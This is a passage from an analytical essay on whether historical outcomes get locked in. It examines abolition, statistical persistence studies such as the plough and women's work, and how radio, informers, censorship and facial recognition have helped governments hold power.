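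Slavery could still have been bound to end for reasons other than falling profits. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes a long debate over whether economic change, Enlightenment values or some other force would have ended it anyway, with abolitionists only hastening the end. The strongest evidence that it would have ended anyway is that several governments acted within 15 years of each other. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, Denmark announced in 1792 that it would end its slave trade, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794.

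But these events were connected. Quakers in Philadelphia and London wrote to each other, and Danish ministers expected Britain to ban the trade soon. The French decision followed a massive revolt by enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Napoleon restored slavery in other French colonies in 1802.

Revolts complicate MacAskill's argument in another way. The book concentrates on British campaigners because their behaviour is harder to explain than slave resistance. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* quotes its reasoning, including Brown's remark that the causes of slave resistance "do not seem particularly mysterious". Resistance is easy to explain, but it could still have been a powerful cause of abolition. Tens of thousands of people joined a rising in Jamaica at the end of 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted for abolition. Enslaved people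 would have gone on rebelling even if no committee had met in London. If rebellions would eventually have made slavery too costly to defend, abolition was less contingent than a history of the campaigners suggests.

Evidence from prices and petitions helps to separate these views. If slavery was dying in 1807, buyers should have expected its decline and already been paying less for plantations and enslaved workers, after allowing for short slumps in the sugar market. More than 10,000 people in Manchester signed a petition against the slave trade in the winter of 1787–88, although the town sold cloth to slave traders and spun cotton that enslaved people had grown. Those signatures are hard to explain by economic interest.

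The third kind of evidence, comparisons between countries, mostly counts against the idea that economic development was enough to end slavery. The Netherlands was rich and commercial but had no mass movement against slavery. It gave up the slave trade in 1814 under British pressure and kept slavery in Suriname until 1863. Cuban planters used steam-powered mills and railways alongside slave labour, which remained legal there until 1886. Nazi Germany had millions of forced labourers in 1944, many of them in modern factories.

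None of this can show whether slavery would have lasted indefinitely without the British campaign. Most earlier societies that failed to produce an abolitionist movement were agricultural, so they can't show what an industrial society would have done. Later societies aren't an independent test, because Britain was using its navy and treaties to suppress the slave trade. According to HistPhil, almost all current scholarship on abolitionism at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. That is a narrower claim than MacAskill's suggestion that slavery might never have ended. The review *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future* explains that the book's idea of contingency includes how long an outcome would have taken to occur anyway. A fifty-year delay would have condemned millions more people to slavery, but it would not have been lock-in.

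### What made these changes possible

In all three cases, some authority could make everyone change together. A Swede who started driving on the right alone would have caused a crash, and a Turkish newspaper that switched to the Latin alphabet alone would have lost its readers. A planter who freed his enslaved workers while others kept theirs would have lost money to competitors, but Parliament could free nearly everyone at once and compensate the owners. Parliament could also outvote the planters. Some of them sat for British constituencies, but the colonies elected no members. In the United States, where slaveholders held a large share of the seats in Congress, ending slavery took a civil war.

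The change was much cheaper in Turkey because there was little to replace, and Sweden would have paid far less in 1943 than it did in 1967. But change was possible even when there was a lot to replace. The British government bought out a huge existing investment, though that meant rewarding the people who had done the harm.

Examples from abroad also helped. Swedes could see that driving on the right worked in neighboring countries, and Turks had seen Azerbaijan try a Latin alphabet. British abolitionists had fewer helpful examples, because Pennsylvania had only begun to end slavery and the revolt in Saint-Domingue frightened many people in Britain.

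Organised dissent mattered most where powerful people gained from the existing arrangement. Around 400,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, and well over a million signed against slavery in 1833. British abolitionists could print pamphlets and hold meetings that would have been dangerous in South Carolina. Atatürk's one-party government needed no such campaign because the government itself wanted the new alphabet. In Sweden, parliament overruled the position with the most support.

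An authority strong enough to undo an arrangement can also impose one. Around 1940 the Soviet government made Azerbaijan and the other Turkic republics replace their new Latin alphabets with Cyrillic. The change separated them from Turkey's newspapers and books, and from what they had printed since the 1920s. Azerbaijan readopted Latin letters in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up.

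## Statistical studies of effects that last for centuries

Economists have tried to avoid the selection bias of case histories with persistence studies. They collect data on as many countries, districts or ethnic groups as they can, and test whether a condition in the distant past predicts an outcome today. Research on the plough is a good example because it connects a technology to a social norm, and because several researchers have re-analysed the original study and reached different conclusions.

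### The plough and women's work

In *Woman's Role in Economic Development* (1970), the economist Ester Boserup compared two kinds of farming. In shifting cultivation, people clear a plot, work it with hoes or digging sticks, and later move on to another. In plough farming, people turn the soil of permanent fields, usually with animals. Pulling a plough or controlling an ox takes upper-body strength and a strong grip, which gives men an advantage. Ploughing also reduces the need for weeding, a job that women and children usually did. A woman looking after a small child can also put down a hoe more easily and safely than leave a team of oxen.

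Preparing the soil takes about a third of the time people spend farming. Boserup argued that men in plough societies therefore worked in the fields while women worked in and around the home, and that people came to see this division as natural. They might still see it that way after their families had left farming. If so, a tool that farmers adopted thousands of years ago still affects whether women take paid jobs in modern cities, although nobody planned that effect.

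*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested this idea with the *Ethnographic Atlas*, the anthropologist George Peter Murdock's database of 1,265 ethnic groups. The atlas describes each group as it was before industrialisation, although most descriptions date from between 1900 and 1950. Of the 1,156 groups with information about ploughs, 159 had used them.

Women did less of the farming in those 159 groups. On a five-point scale from "males only" to "females only", the plough groups scored 0.88 points lower, which is most of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely groups typically differ). Women did less soil preparation, and also less planting, crop tending and harvesting. They did not do significantly more of any of the nine other tasks the researchers studied, such as gathering fuel and trading.

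The researchers matched these groups to 7,612 modern language groups and a detailed map of the world's population. This let them estimate what share of each country's people had ancestors who used ploughs. The measure is based on ancestry rather than location, so the United States counts as a plough country mainly because of its European settlers.

In 2000, about 51 percent of women were in the labour force in the average country. After the researchers controlled for income, climate and several features of the ancestral societies, the figure was 12.4 percentage points lower in countries where everyone's ancestors had ploughed than in countries where nobody's had. The share of firms with a woman among the principal owners was also 15 points lower, and women's share of seats in parliament was 5 points lower.

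This correlation does not show that the plough was the cause, because societies that already kept women at home might have been quicker to adopt a tool that suited men. Alesina and colleagues therefore made several further comparisons, with very different results.

| Who the researchers compared | How much lower women's labour force participation was with plough ancestry |
|---|---|
| Countries | 12.4 points |
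| Districts within the same country | 0.2 points (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Ethnic groups within the same district | 4.0 points |
| Countries, using crop suitability | 21.6 to 25.0 points |
| Daughters of immigrants to the United States | 4.3 to 6.2 points |

The district comparison used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their lives and opinions. Within the same country, women in districts with more plough ancestry were just as likely to work as women in other districts. But people in those districts were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, though this estimate was only marginally significant. The survey was not well suited to this comparison, because the researchers had to guess people's ancestry from where they lived, and in about half of the countries the plough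 measure did not vary between districts.

Censuses in eight countries recorded people's ethnicity directly. Among 4.5 million women, those from plough-using groups were 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than other women in the same district. The pattern held in six of the countries but not in Mongolia, where people had lived mainly by herding, or in the Philippines, for which the researchers had no explanation.

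The largest estimates come from research on crops. Wheat, barley and rye benefit more from ploughing than millet and sorghum do, because farmers growing them have to prepare a lot of land in a short time. Alesina and colleagues used the suitability of ancestral land for each group of crops as instruments for plough use, much as Rubin used distance from Mainz to study printing.

The two instruments allowed a partial check, because if both are valid they should imply roughly the same effect. For women's labour force participation they did not, and the standard test decisively rejected the assumption that both were valid. The likely reason is that land suited to millet and sorghum hardly predicted whether people had used ploughs, yet it predicted that the share of women working today would be 19 percentage points higher. Something else about such land, or the people who lived on it, must be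 related to women's work. The estimates of 22 to 25 points for employment therefore deserve little weight. The same test did not reject the instruments for firm ownership or seats in parliament.

The immigrant comparison was meant to separate the effect of beliefs from that of surroundings. If laws and employers in plough countries were keeping women at home, the difference should disappear among women who grew up elsewhere. It shrank but did not disappear. American-born women whose parents came from plough countries were 4.3 to 6.2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force, and the association was similar for women whose husbands had plough ancestry. The researchers suggest that beliefs passed down in families account for roughly 35 to 50 percent of the difference between countries. But emigrants are not typical of the countries they leave, and many settle near people from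 the same place, so their children's surroundings may differ more than the comparison assumes.

Even if all these estimates are right, they describe something much weaker than lock-in. Plough ancestry accounts for about 6 percent of the variation between countries in women's labour force participation. Among American women aged 35 to 44, participation rose from 25 percent in 1950 to 46 percent in 1970. That twenty-year rise is larger than the estimated difference between countries whose ancestors used the plough and other countries. A persistence study can't detect a norm weakening equally in every country, because the differences between countries stay the same.

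### Why neighbouring places can mislead

Norway and Sweden both have a history of ploughing, and they also have similar religions, incomes and laws. A researcher who treats them as separate evidence about the plough is probably counting much of the same evidence twice. This tendency of nearby places to resemble each other, called spatial autocorrelation, can make unrelated things look connected.

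Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, used invented data to demonstrate the problem. They placed 250 imaginary towns at random on a square map. A computer separately generated two numbers for each town, a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". Neighbouring towns had similar values for each variable, but neither variable influenced the other.

They then tested whether the first predicted the second. Researchers usually judge such a result by its t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance. When observations are independent and there is no real effect, the t-statistic is above about 2 or below about -2 only 5 percent of the time, so researchers conventionally call results outside that range "significant".

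| Size of the t-statistic | How often it occurred between unrelated variables |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | 38% |
| Above 3 | 21% |
| Above 4 | 8% |

In the invented data, a t-statistic of 4.4 was as rare as a t-statistic of 2 should be. Neighbouring towns were so similar that 250 of them gave about as much information about the average as 12 independent towns would have. Including broad trends, such as the difference in income between northern and southern Italy, would have made the problem worse, but the invented data left them out.

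The t-statistics in persistence studies are often 4 or 5, which had seemed too large to come from chance or from trying many analyses. The t-statistic was about 4.5 in the plough regression that Conley and Kelly re-examined. They replaced the plough data with artificial patterns that were clustered in a similar way but had no connection with women's work. The original method found a "significant" effect in 30 percent of these tests, when the rate should have been about 5 percent.

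To fix this, they add a few variables that together describe a smooth surface over the map, so that a gradual change across a continent no longer counts as evidence for the historical cause. They also divide the places into a small number of large regions, usually four, and use those regions to calculate the margin of error. With four regions, a t-statistic must exceed 3.2 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

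Conley and Kelly applied this to one leading result from each of 30 persistence studies in prominent journals. Most of the original studies had reported a p-value below 0.01, meaning that a relationship at least that strong would appear by chance less than 1 percent of the time if no real one existed. Only two results remained significant at 5 percent. One linked the Spanish Inquisition to lower incomes today, and the other linked higher levels of trust to folk tales in which tricksters are punished. The plough result was no longer significant, with a p-value of 0.18.

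The plough may have had an effect despite the p-value of 0.18. A real effect could easily fail to reach significance in such a demanding test, with only 139 countries and neighbouring ones so alike. Conley and Kelly stress that they are not trying to disprove any individual study. They write that history's influence might be as strong as its proponents believe or as slight as most historians suspect, but "we just cannot tell with the data at hand."

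### Why re-analyses of the plough disagree

The plough result held up well when Baiardi and Naghi (2024) re-analysed it with machine-learning methods. FORRT's *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, quotes their conclusion that the effect on women's employment was even larger than in the original. These methods can allow for complicated relationships between the control variables and the outcome, so they address the possibility that the original study controlled for income or climate too crudely. They don't by themselves solve the problem of counting similar neighbours as separate evidence.

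*Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality* (Vu, 2025) did correct for spatial autocorrelation and still found that women's participation was 11 to 18 points lower in plough countries. Men's participation was not significantly lower there, though it might have been if the plough had simply led to economies with fewer jobs. Vu also found that countries with plough ancestry had more traditional stories that portray men as violent and active and women as dependent and domestic. This fits Boserup's idea that the plough changed beliefs, although it could also mean that societies with such beliefs were more likely to adopt the plough.

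Vu disagrees with Conley and Kelly mainly because they treat broad geographical patterns differently. Vu's model lets each country's outcome depend partly on the outcomes of other countries, with closer ones counting for more. It leaves most large-scale patterns in place as possible evidence for an effect of the plough. Conley and Kelly use a smooth surface that removes these patterns. The surface accounts for 74 percent of the variation in plough ancestry, so their test relies on the remaining 26 percent.

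The surface affects the result more than the stricter margin of error does. When Conley and Kelly included the surface but calculated the margin of error in the ordinary way, the p-value was 0.28, even further from significance. With simpler controls for world region and distance from the equator, and the original margin of error, it was 0.045.

There are reasonable arguments both for removing broad geographic patterns from the data and for keeping them. Ploughs spread across most of Europe, North Africa and much of Asia, so any effect they had would probably appear as a broad pattern, and removing such patterns could remove the effect too. But states, writing and the major religions spread across much of the same territory, so researchers who keep the broad pattern may attribute the effects of these to the plough. Correcting the margin of error can't solve this, because too few places had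 ploughs without the others.

The comparison of ethnic groups within districts avoids some of this difficulty, and Conley and Kelly did not re-analyse it. Its estimate of 4 points is therefore harder to dismiss than the 12.4 points between countries. But the 4.5 million women compared within districts belonged to only 150 ethnic groups, with just five in Chile, and the groups may have differed in many ways besides their farming.

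The immigrant evidence looks weaker than it did in 2013. Vu repeated the analysis with a survey from 2017 to 2022 that covered immigrants' children in 75 countries, many of which the original study had not included. Plough ancestry did not significantly predict whether they thought men had more right to scarce jobs. The new sample had at most 5,846 people, compared with about 15,500 in the original European one, so the new analysis could have missed a small effect. The original European result also fell by about half when the researchers did not adjust for income in the parents' country.

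### How large the effects are, and the legacy of slavery

The plough is only one case, and persistence studies vary in quality. Sevilla's *Persistence*, a review hosted on the website of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, re-analysed seven such studies. It found that when the historical condition was one standard deviation higher, the modern outcome differed by about 0.28 standard deviations. In the analyses that tried to isolate cause and effect, the figure was 0.11. In a simple comparison, correlations of those sizes would account for roughly 8 percent and 1 percent of the variation between places.

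Sevilla calls these averages naive. They combine studies of very different subjects, and they are likely to be too high because journals prefer to publish strong results. Sevilla rated the evidence for the plough's effect as weak because, in the review's version of the analysis, the result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing just two hypotheses. The original study reported three main outcomes, which would call for a stricter correction.

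Sevilla rated only one study as strong evidence of a lasting correlation. It argued that the medieval Church's restrictions on marriage between relatives had weakened extended families and made people more individualistic. Sevilla checked that study for spatial autocorrelation and found no sign of it. But when Conley and Kelly, who were also concerned about spatial autocorrelation, re-analysed the study's link between family structure and individualism, they got a p-value of 0.28.

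Two of the seven studies dealt with Africa's slave trades. Nathan Nunn (2008) found that the countries from which traders had taken the most people between 1400 and 1900 were poorer in 2000. Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon (2011) found that people whose ethnic groups had lost the most people to the trades were less likely to trust their neighbours and relatives. They suggested that mistrust had been a sensible response at a time when acquaintances might kidnap people or trick them into slavery, and that parents had passed it on to their children.

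Sevilla considered the evidence in both studies moderate. But the study of incomes covered only 52 countries, and its attempt to establish causation failed once Sevilla controlled for how prosperous each place had been before colonisation. Conley and Kelly obtained p-values of 0.24 for incomes and 0.58 for trust, even though the trust survey had more than 17,000 respondents. Surveying more people in the same places helps little if neighbours give such similar answers.

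Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen found that white Southerners who live in counties where a larger share of the population was enslaved in 1860 are now more likely to oppose affirmative action and to express resentment towards Black people. They argue that after emancipation, white landowners in those counties had the most to gain from keeping Black workers poor and unable to vote, and that the attitudes that supported this outlasted the economic incentive. The association was weaker where farmers had adopted tractors early and so needed fewer labourers. If their explanation is right, the tractor helped to weaken attitudes that the cotton gin had helped to entrench. The main result had a p-value of 0.20 in the re-analysis by Conley and Kelly.

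Historians have direct evidence that slavery harmed the people who lived under it or soon after, and these weak results don't cast doubt on that. The uncertainty is about whether differences between places today are due to how much slavery each one had or to other ways the places have differed since.

### Stable climates and old traditions

Some societies seem to give up traditions much faster than others. Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, who also worked on the plough study, proposed an explanation in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021). Each generation can copy its parents or work out for itself what would be best. If conditions have hardly changed, copying takes little effort and usually gives good results, because customs that suited the parents will suit the children too. If conditions keep changing, old customs are a poor guide and people who rely on them do worse.

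Giuliano and Nunn tested this with estimates of past climate. They divided the years from 500 to 1900 into 20-year generations and measured how much the climate where each population's ancestors lived had varied from one generation to the next. People whose ancestors had experienced more variation said that tradition was less important to them. They also kept fewer of their ancestors' customs. Among Indigenous peoples in the United States and Canada, for example, those from less stable climates were less likely to still speak their traditional language.

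This could explain why persistence studies get inconsistent results, since lasting effects would appear only among populations that hold on to tradition. Vu tried to test this by combining the climate measure with plough ancestry in the survey of immigrants' children. People with plough ancestry were more likely to say that men had more right to scarce jobs, provided their ancestors' climate had been stable.

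The result supports the original plough study less than it first appears to. In all nine versions of Vu's analysis, the estimated effect of plough ancestry has already fallen to about zero, or reversed, at the average level of climate instability. The theory predicts that a norm should fade faster in unstable climates, but it doesn't explain why people with plough ancestry would end up more egalitarian than others. When Vu made the same adjustment to the original American and European samples, the climate had no clear influence on the plough's effect.

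The link between climate and tradition is also a persistence result, and it has the same weaknesses as the others. Conley and Kelly re-analysed the comparison of how important tradition is to people in 72 countries. The p-value was 0.07 under their main method, lower than for most of the 30 studies, but 0.28 when they simply controlled for world region and distance from the equator.

The theory is still plausible, and it can be applied to AI without relying on these estimates. If AI changes working and family life every few years, parents' customs will be less useful to their children, and people may abandon them sooner. This would make accidental entrenchment of the kind Boserup described less likely, but rulers could still entrench a norm deliberately by enforcing it.

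### Irrigation and autocracy

The plough studies are about norms, but researchers have also asked whether farming technology influenced who held power. In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), the historian Karl Wittfogel argued that large irrigation works produced despotic governments in places such as China, Egypt and Mesopotamia. In his account, digging canals and controlling floods required thousands of workers and a central administration to direct them. A ruler could also use that administration to collect taxes and suppress opponents, and no other group was organised well enough to resist.

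The historical evidence counts against this theory. The archaeologist Robert Adams found that in Mesopotamia, large state-run canal systems generally came after the first states, so they could not have created those states. Farmers have also managed irrigation without a despot. In Bali, local associations of rice growers have shared out water for centuries.

Jeanet Bentzen, Nicolai Kaarsen and Asger Wingender gave a different explanation in *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2017). In dry areas, farming depends on irrigation, so a few landowners can control it by controlling the water, which they couldn't do if rain watered the crops. These landowners become rich and have a lot to lose from democracy.

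To test this, Bentzen and colleagues used climate and geography to identify places where farming would have depended on irrigation. They didn't use existing irrigation systems because a strong government might have built them. Countries where farming would have depended on irrigation scored about 6 points lower on a 21-point democracy scale than countries with enough rain. The researchers found similar differences between regions of the same country. Land ownership was also more unequal where farming depended on irrigation, as their explanation predicts.

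This study was not one of the 30 that Conley and Kelly re-examined, but it probably has the same problem. Countries that rely on irrigation are concentrated in the Middle East, North Africa and Central Asia. Many of them also have oil or a history of rule by the same empires, so they provide few independent tests. Irrigation also does not make autocracy inevitable, since farmers in California and Israel depend on it heavily under elected governments.

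The argument about landowners is more relevant to AI than Wittfogel's original theory. It requires only that a few people can deny others something they need and can turn their wealth into political influence, even if the technology is simple enough to run without a state. Whether AI will be like that depends on how many organisations can supply it, which we cannot learn from the history of canals.

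### Rice and wheat on Chinese state farms

A problem for all these studies is that nobody assigned ancestors to ploughs or canals at random. The Chinese government came close to doing so with rice and wheat when it set up state farms after 1949 and sent people from elsewhere to work on them. Thomas Talhelm and Xiawei Dong (2024) studied two of these farms in Ningxia, in north-west China, which had similar climates and histories. One grew rice and the other wheat, and the people sent there had not chosen between them.

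Talhelm had argued that growing rice makes people more collectivist, meaning they give more weight to their relationships and less to themselves as individuals. Traditional rice farming takes about twice as much labour as wheat, so families have to help one another at planting and harvest. They also have to agree on when to flood and drain their fields. In earlier research, students from rice-growing parts of China had given more collectivist answers, but those areas are mostly in the south, where the climate, dialects and local history also differ.

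On the state farms, Talhelm and Dong gave a little over 200 people three psychological tests. In the first, people drew a diagram of their friendships, and wheat farmers drew their own circle larger, relative to their friends' circles, than rice farmers did. In the second, people said how they would treat a friend and a stranger in a business deal, and rice farmers favoured the friend more than wheat farmers did. In the third, people paired two items from sets such as a train, a bus and a railway track. Rice farmers were more likely than wheat farmers to pair items that are used together, such as the train and the track, rather than items of the same category, such as the train and the bus.

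This is better evidence of causation than the comparisons between countries, because differences in latitude, ancient history or the choices of the farmers' ancestors cannot easily explain it. The main weakness is that there were only two farms. If one had a better manager in the 1960s, or a closer relationship with a nearby town, that could have affected everyone who lived there, and testing more people on the same farms would not reveal it.

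If the crops did cause these differences, they did so within a few decades. That supports the claim that farming technology can change how people think, but it weakens the case that such effects last for centuries. Northern and southern China may differ today because people there grew different crops a thousand years ago, or because many of them were still growing different crops in living memory. Researchers would need to follow families who have stopped farming to find out whether the attitudes can persist without it.

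## Radio, censorship and surveillance as tools for holding power

Governments have used radio, censorship and surveillance deliberately to influence what people think and do, whereas the officials who sent people to grow rice in Ningxia were not trying to change how those people treated their friends. This makes these technologies closer to the feared uses of AI than ploughs or canals are. Their effects are also easier to study, because transmitters, informers and cameras reached some places more than others, and researchers can look for results within years instead of centuries.

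### German radio under two governments

The Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, controlled radio and mostly kept the Nazis off it. From the late 1920s, stations carried political news that favoured the government. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, five weeks before the last election that other parties could contest, and the Nazis immediately began campaigning on the same stations.

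Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with good and poor radio reception. Reception depended partly on distance from the transmitter and the hills in between, which had little to do with local politics. While the Weimar government controlled radio news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where reception was good. The effect reversed during the campaign of early 1933. Radio then helped the Nazis recruit party members, and once they were firmly in power, it led to more anti-Semitic acts and more denunciations of Jews by ordinary citizens.

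The Nazi share of the vote rose from 33.1 percent in November 1932 to 43.9 percent in March 1933. Radio can explain only part of that rise, since most households had no set, and the Nazis were also arresting opponents and breaking up their meetings. Comparing towns with better and worse radio reception helps to separate the effect of the broadcasts from that of the intimidation, because the intimidation did not depend on reception.

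Adena and colleagues found that radio propaganda against Jews worked best where anti-Semitism had long been common and had the opposite effect where it had been rare. Radio therefore widened existing differences between towns, which would not have helped a ruler who wanted everyone to share the same values. It may still have been enough for holding power, because a dictatorship that relies on denunciations needs only a few willing neighbours in each street.

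### Informers in East Germany

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s. The informers were ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi also tapped telephones, but it regarded informers as its main weapon.

The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented, so simply comparing heavily watched places with lightly watched ones would be misleading. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) instead compares neighbouring counties on either side of Stasi district borders. Party leaders in East Berlin made almost all other decisions centrally, but each Stasi district office chose its own methods, and some recruited far more informers than others. The neighbouring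 counties therefore had the same laws and often similar economies, but different numbers of informers. To exclude purely local reasons for recruiting, the researchers predict each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district.

They then used a survey that had followed East Germans since 1990, and classified people by where they had lived just before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they later moved. The results compare counties that differed by about 14 informers per 10,000 people, when the average was 38. People from the more heavily watched counties had 0.1 standard deviations less trust in strangers in 2003 and 2008. Between 1991 and 2010, their monthly income was 84 euros lower and they spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. In the version published in a journal in 2021, Lichter and colleagues again found less trust and worse economic outcomes.

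The border comparison is imperfect. When the government drew the districts in 1952, it tried to group certain industries together, such as mining and textiles, though the researchers adjusted for this. An unusually zealous Stasi chief may also have worked with similarly zealous party officials, whose other activities could have done some of the damage.

If the estimates are right, surveillance made people in heavily watched counties less interested in politics and less inclined to vote for about twenty years after the regime fell, but it did not produce the greater loyalty to socialism that the regime wanted. One of the densest informer networks in history also failed to save the government. When some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the Stasi knew who many of the organisers were, but the authorities did not use force to stop the march.

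### What students did with an uncensored internet

China's government blocks many foreign news sites, but people can get around the block with software that costs a few dollars a month. In an experiment that began in 2015, Chen and Yang (2019, *The Impact of Media Censorship*) gave some of roughly 1,800 Beijing university students this software for free and followed the students for 18 months.

Free access alone barely changed what students knew about politics. About half never activated the software, and hardly any of the others used it to read blocked news. Chen and Yang also paid some students for correct answers to quizzes about articles on the Chinese-language website of the *New York Times*. Many of these students kept reading blocked news after the payments stopped.

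Reading uncensored material changed the students' opinions as well as their knowledge. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, reports that newly exposed students were 42.4 percent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64 percent more likely to consider studying abroad. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government. However, these students attended leading universities and could leave more easily than most people, and their interest in studying abroad does not show that they would join a protest.

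Students passed on only a little of what they had learned. Had they passed on much more, censorship could have failed after only a few people got round it. To use invented numbers, suppose that five in every hundred students start reading blocked news, and that every five people who know a story tell one more. The five students tell one other person, who is unlikely to tell anyone else, so the story reaches only about six people. Chen and Yang calibrated a model of this kind to their results and concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if a large number of citizens gained access to the open internet.

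Most of East Germany could receive West German television, but the area around Dresden could not. Using surveys from the late 1980s, the political scientists Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) found that access to West German television made young East Germans more satisfied with the regime. These young viewers mostly watched it for entertainment.

Low demand for political news is partly a result of censorship, since people who have never read a blocked newspaper can't easily tell what they are missing. Yang told the American Economic Association that people who want to open up the flow of information "have to carefully think about the demand" as well as the supply. Low demand makes censorship easy to maintain, but also vulnerable to events that make people curious. When Chinese cities went into lockdown in early 2020, more people began using blocked sites such as Twitter. Keng-Chi Chang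 and colleagues (2022) found that many of them went on to read about sensitive political subjects unrelated to the virus.

### Facial recognition, protest and the firms that supply it

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether facial recognition helps the Chinese police prevent unrest, and whether police contracts help the companies that make the technology. It uses news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and records of about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one of those contracts, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system to cover at least 30 million people.

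Police bought more facial recognition AI and more surveillance cameras after unrest. When a prefecture, an area below the level of a province, had one standard deviation more unrest, its police bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

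Measuring the effect on later protests is harder. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if the technology caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, since a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city join in when others are protesting elsewhere in China. They combined weather records with reports of unrest elsewhere to estimate when conditions favoured unrest in each prefecture, then checked whether those conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

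| What a prefecture had already bought | Increase in unrest when conditions favoured it by one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| An average amount of police facial recognition | 0.92 standard deviations |
| One standard deviation more police facial recognition | 0.69 |
| One standard deviation more police facial recognition and cameras combined | 0.34 |
| One standard deviation more facial recognition for schools, hospitals and other non-police bodies | 0.89 |

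Police facial recognition reduced the effect of favourable conditions by about a quarter, and by more than half when combined with cameras. Purchases by schools and hospitals made no significant difference, so greater wealth or better government in places with more AI probably doesn't explain the reduction. But the estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about a half.

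The technology also seems to have limited surges in unrest more than it reduced the usual level. Under average conditions, a prefecture with one standard deviation more police facial recognition had only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest. The unrest data come from news reports, so the results would look the same if the police had become better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests and for less sensitive events.

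The contracts had a clearer effect on the companies. After winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company released about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half of them were for commercial customers. These companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contracts in similar places came from other public bodies, although very few companies exported.

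Beraja and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which unrest leads to purchases, and purchases both restrain unrest and pay for better technology. This link is stronger than the one Hughes found between BASF and the Nazi government, because the product itself helps the regime keep control. If the cycle continued, it would be a case of increasing returns to power. But they measured the parts of the cycle separately, over a few years, and did not test whether the improved software made later unrest even rarer. The gains might level off, as in Arthur's model. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

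### Censors that can read

The biggest technical change since those data ended is that language models can judge what a piece of writing means. Older censorship software mostly searched for banned words, and people evaded it with puns and allusions. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, intended for a language model that would flag sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police officers who extorted money from businesses. One post used an old saying about monkeys scattering when the tree falls, which a list of banned words would probably have missed.

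Governments can use the same ability for surveillance. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users had worked on code for a tool to monitor social media for discussion of anti-China protests in the West. According to OpenAI, the users claimed that the tool's reports would go to Chinese security services.

Chatbots can also censor their answers. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked models from Chinese and American companies political questions about China, and the Chinese models refused to answer much more often. Students in Chen and Yang's experiment could find the missing articles once somebody told them where to look, but people who get a short, bland reply from a chatbot may not realise that anything is missing.

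China also exports these technologies. In a paper that followed *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and the same colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition in years of domestic unrest. In September 2025, journalists and human rights groups published findings from documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that had supplied internet censorship systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

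The leaks are good evidence of what governments are trying to do, but they don't include a comparison between similar places with and without the new systems. The facial recognition study is more informative about the effect on protest, even though its data end in 2020. Censorship that can detect allusions should be harder to evade, but nobody can infer from a training dataset how many people would have protested without that censorship.

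### Soap operas and smaller families

In Brazil, television helped weaken a family norm, although the government had not asked broadcasters to do this. The military regime that ruled from 1964 to 1985 built a national transmission network to unite a vast country. Globo, a private broadcaster, used the network to show soap operas (*novelas*) to huge evening audiences.

Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) examined 115 *novelas* that Globo broadcast between 1965 and 1999. Of the main female characters under 50, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. By comparison, Brazilian women had about six children each in 1960.

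Globo reached different parts of the country in different years, so the researchers could compare women in areas that already had the signal with women in areas that didn't yet. Once Globo arrived, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or 5 percent of the average. The effect was larger for poorer women. It was also larger for women in the middle and late childbearing years, so women seem to have stopped having children sooner rather than started later.

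Globo's programmes themselves appear to have reduced births. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name their children after *novela* characters, and the arrival of SBT, a rival network that imported many of its shows, had no similar effect on births. But a 5 percent effect can account for only a small part of the more than 50 percent fall in Brazilian fertility between 1960 and 2000.

The regime could block news it disliked and also censored scripts, but a network it had helped build still changed family life in a way the regime had not planned. A ruler who wanted to keep every social norm fixed would have to control entertainment as closely as political news.

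### From decades to centuries

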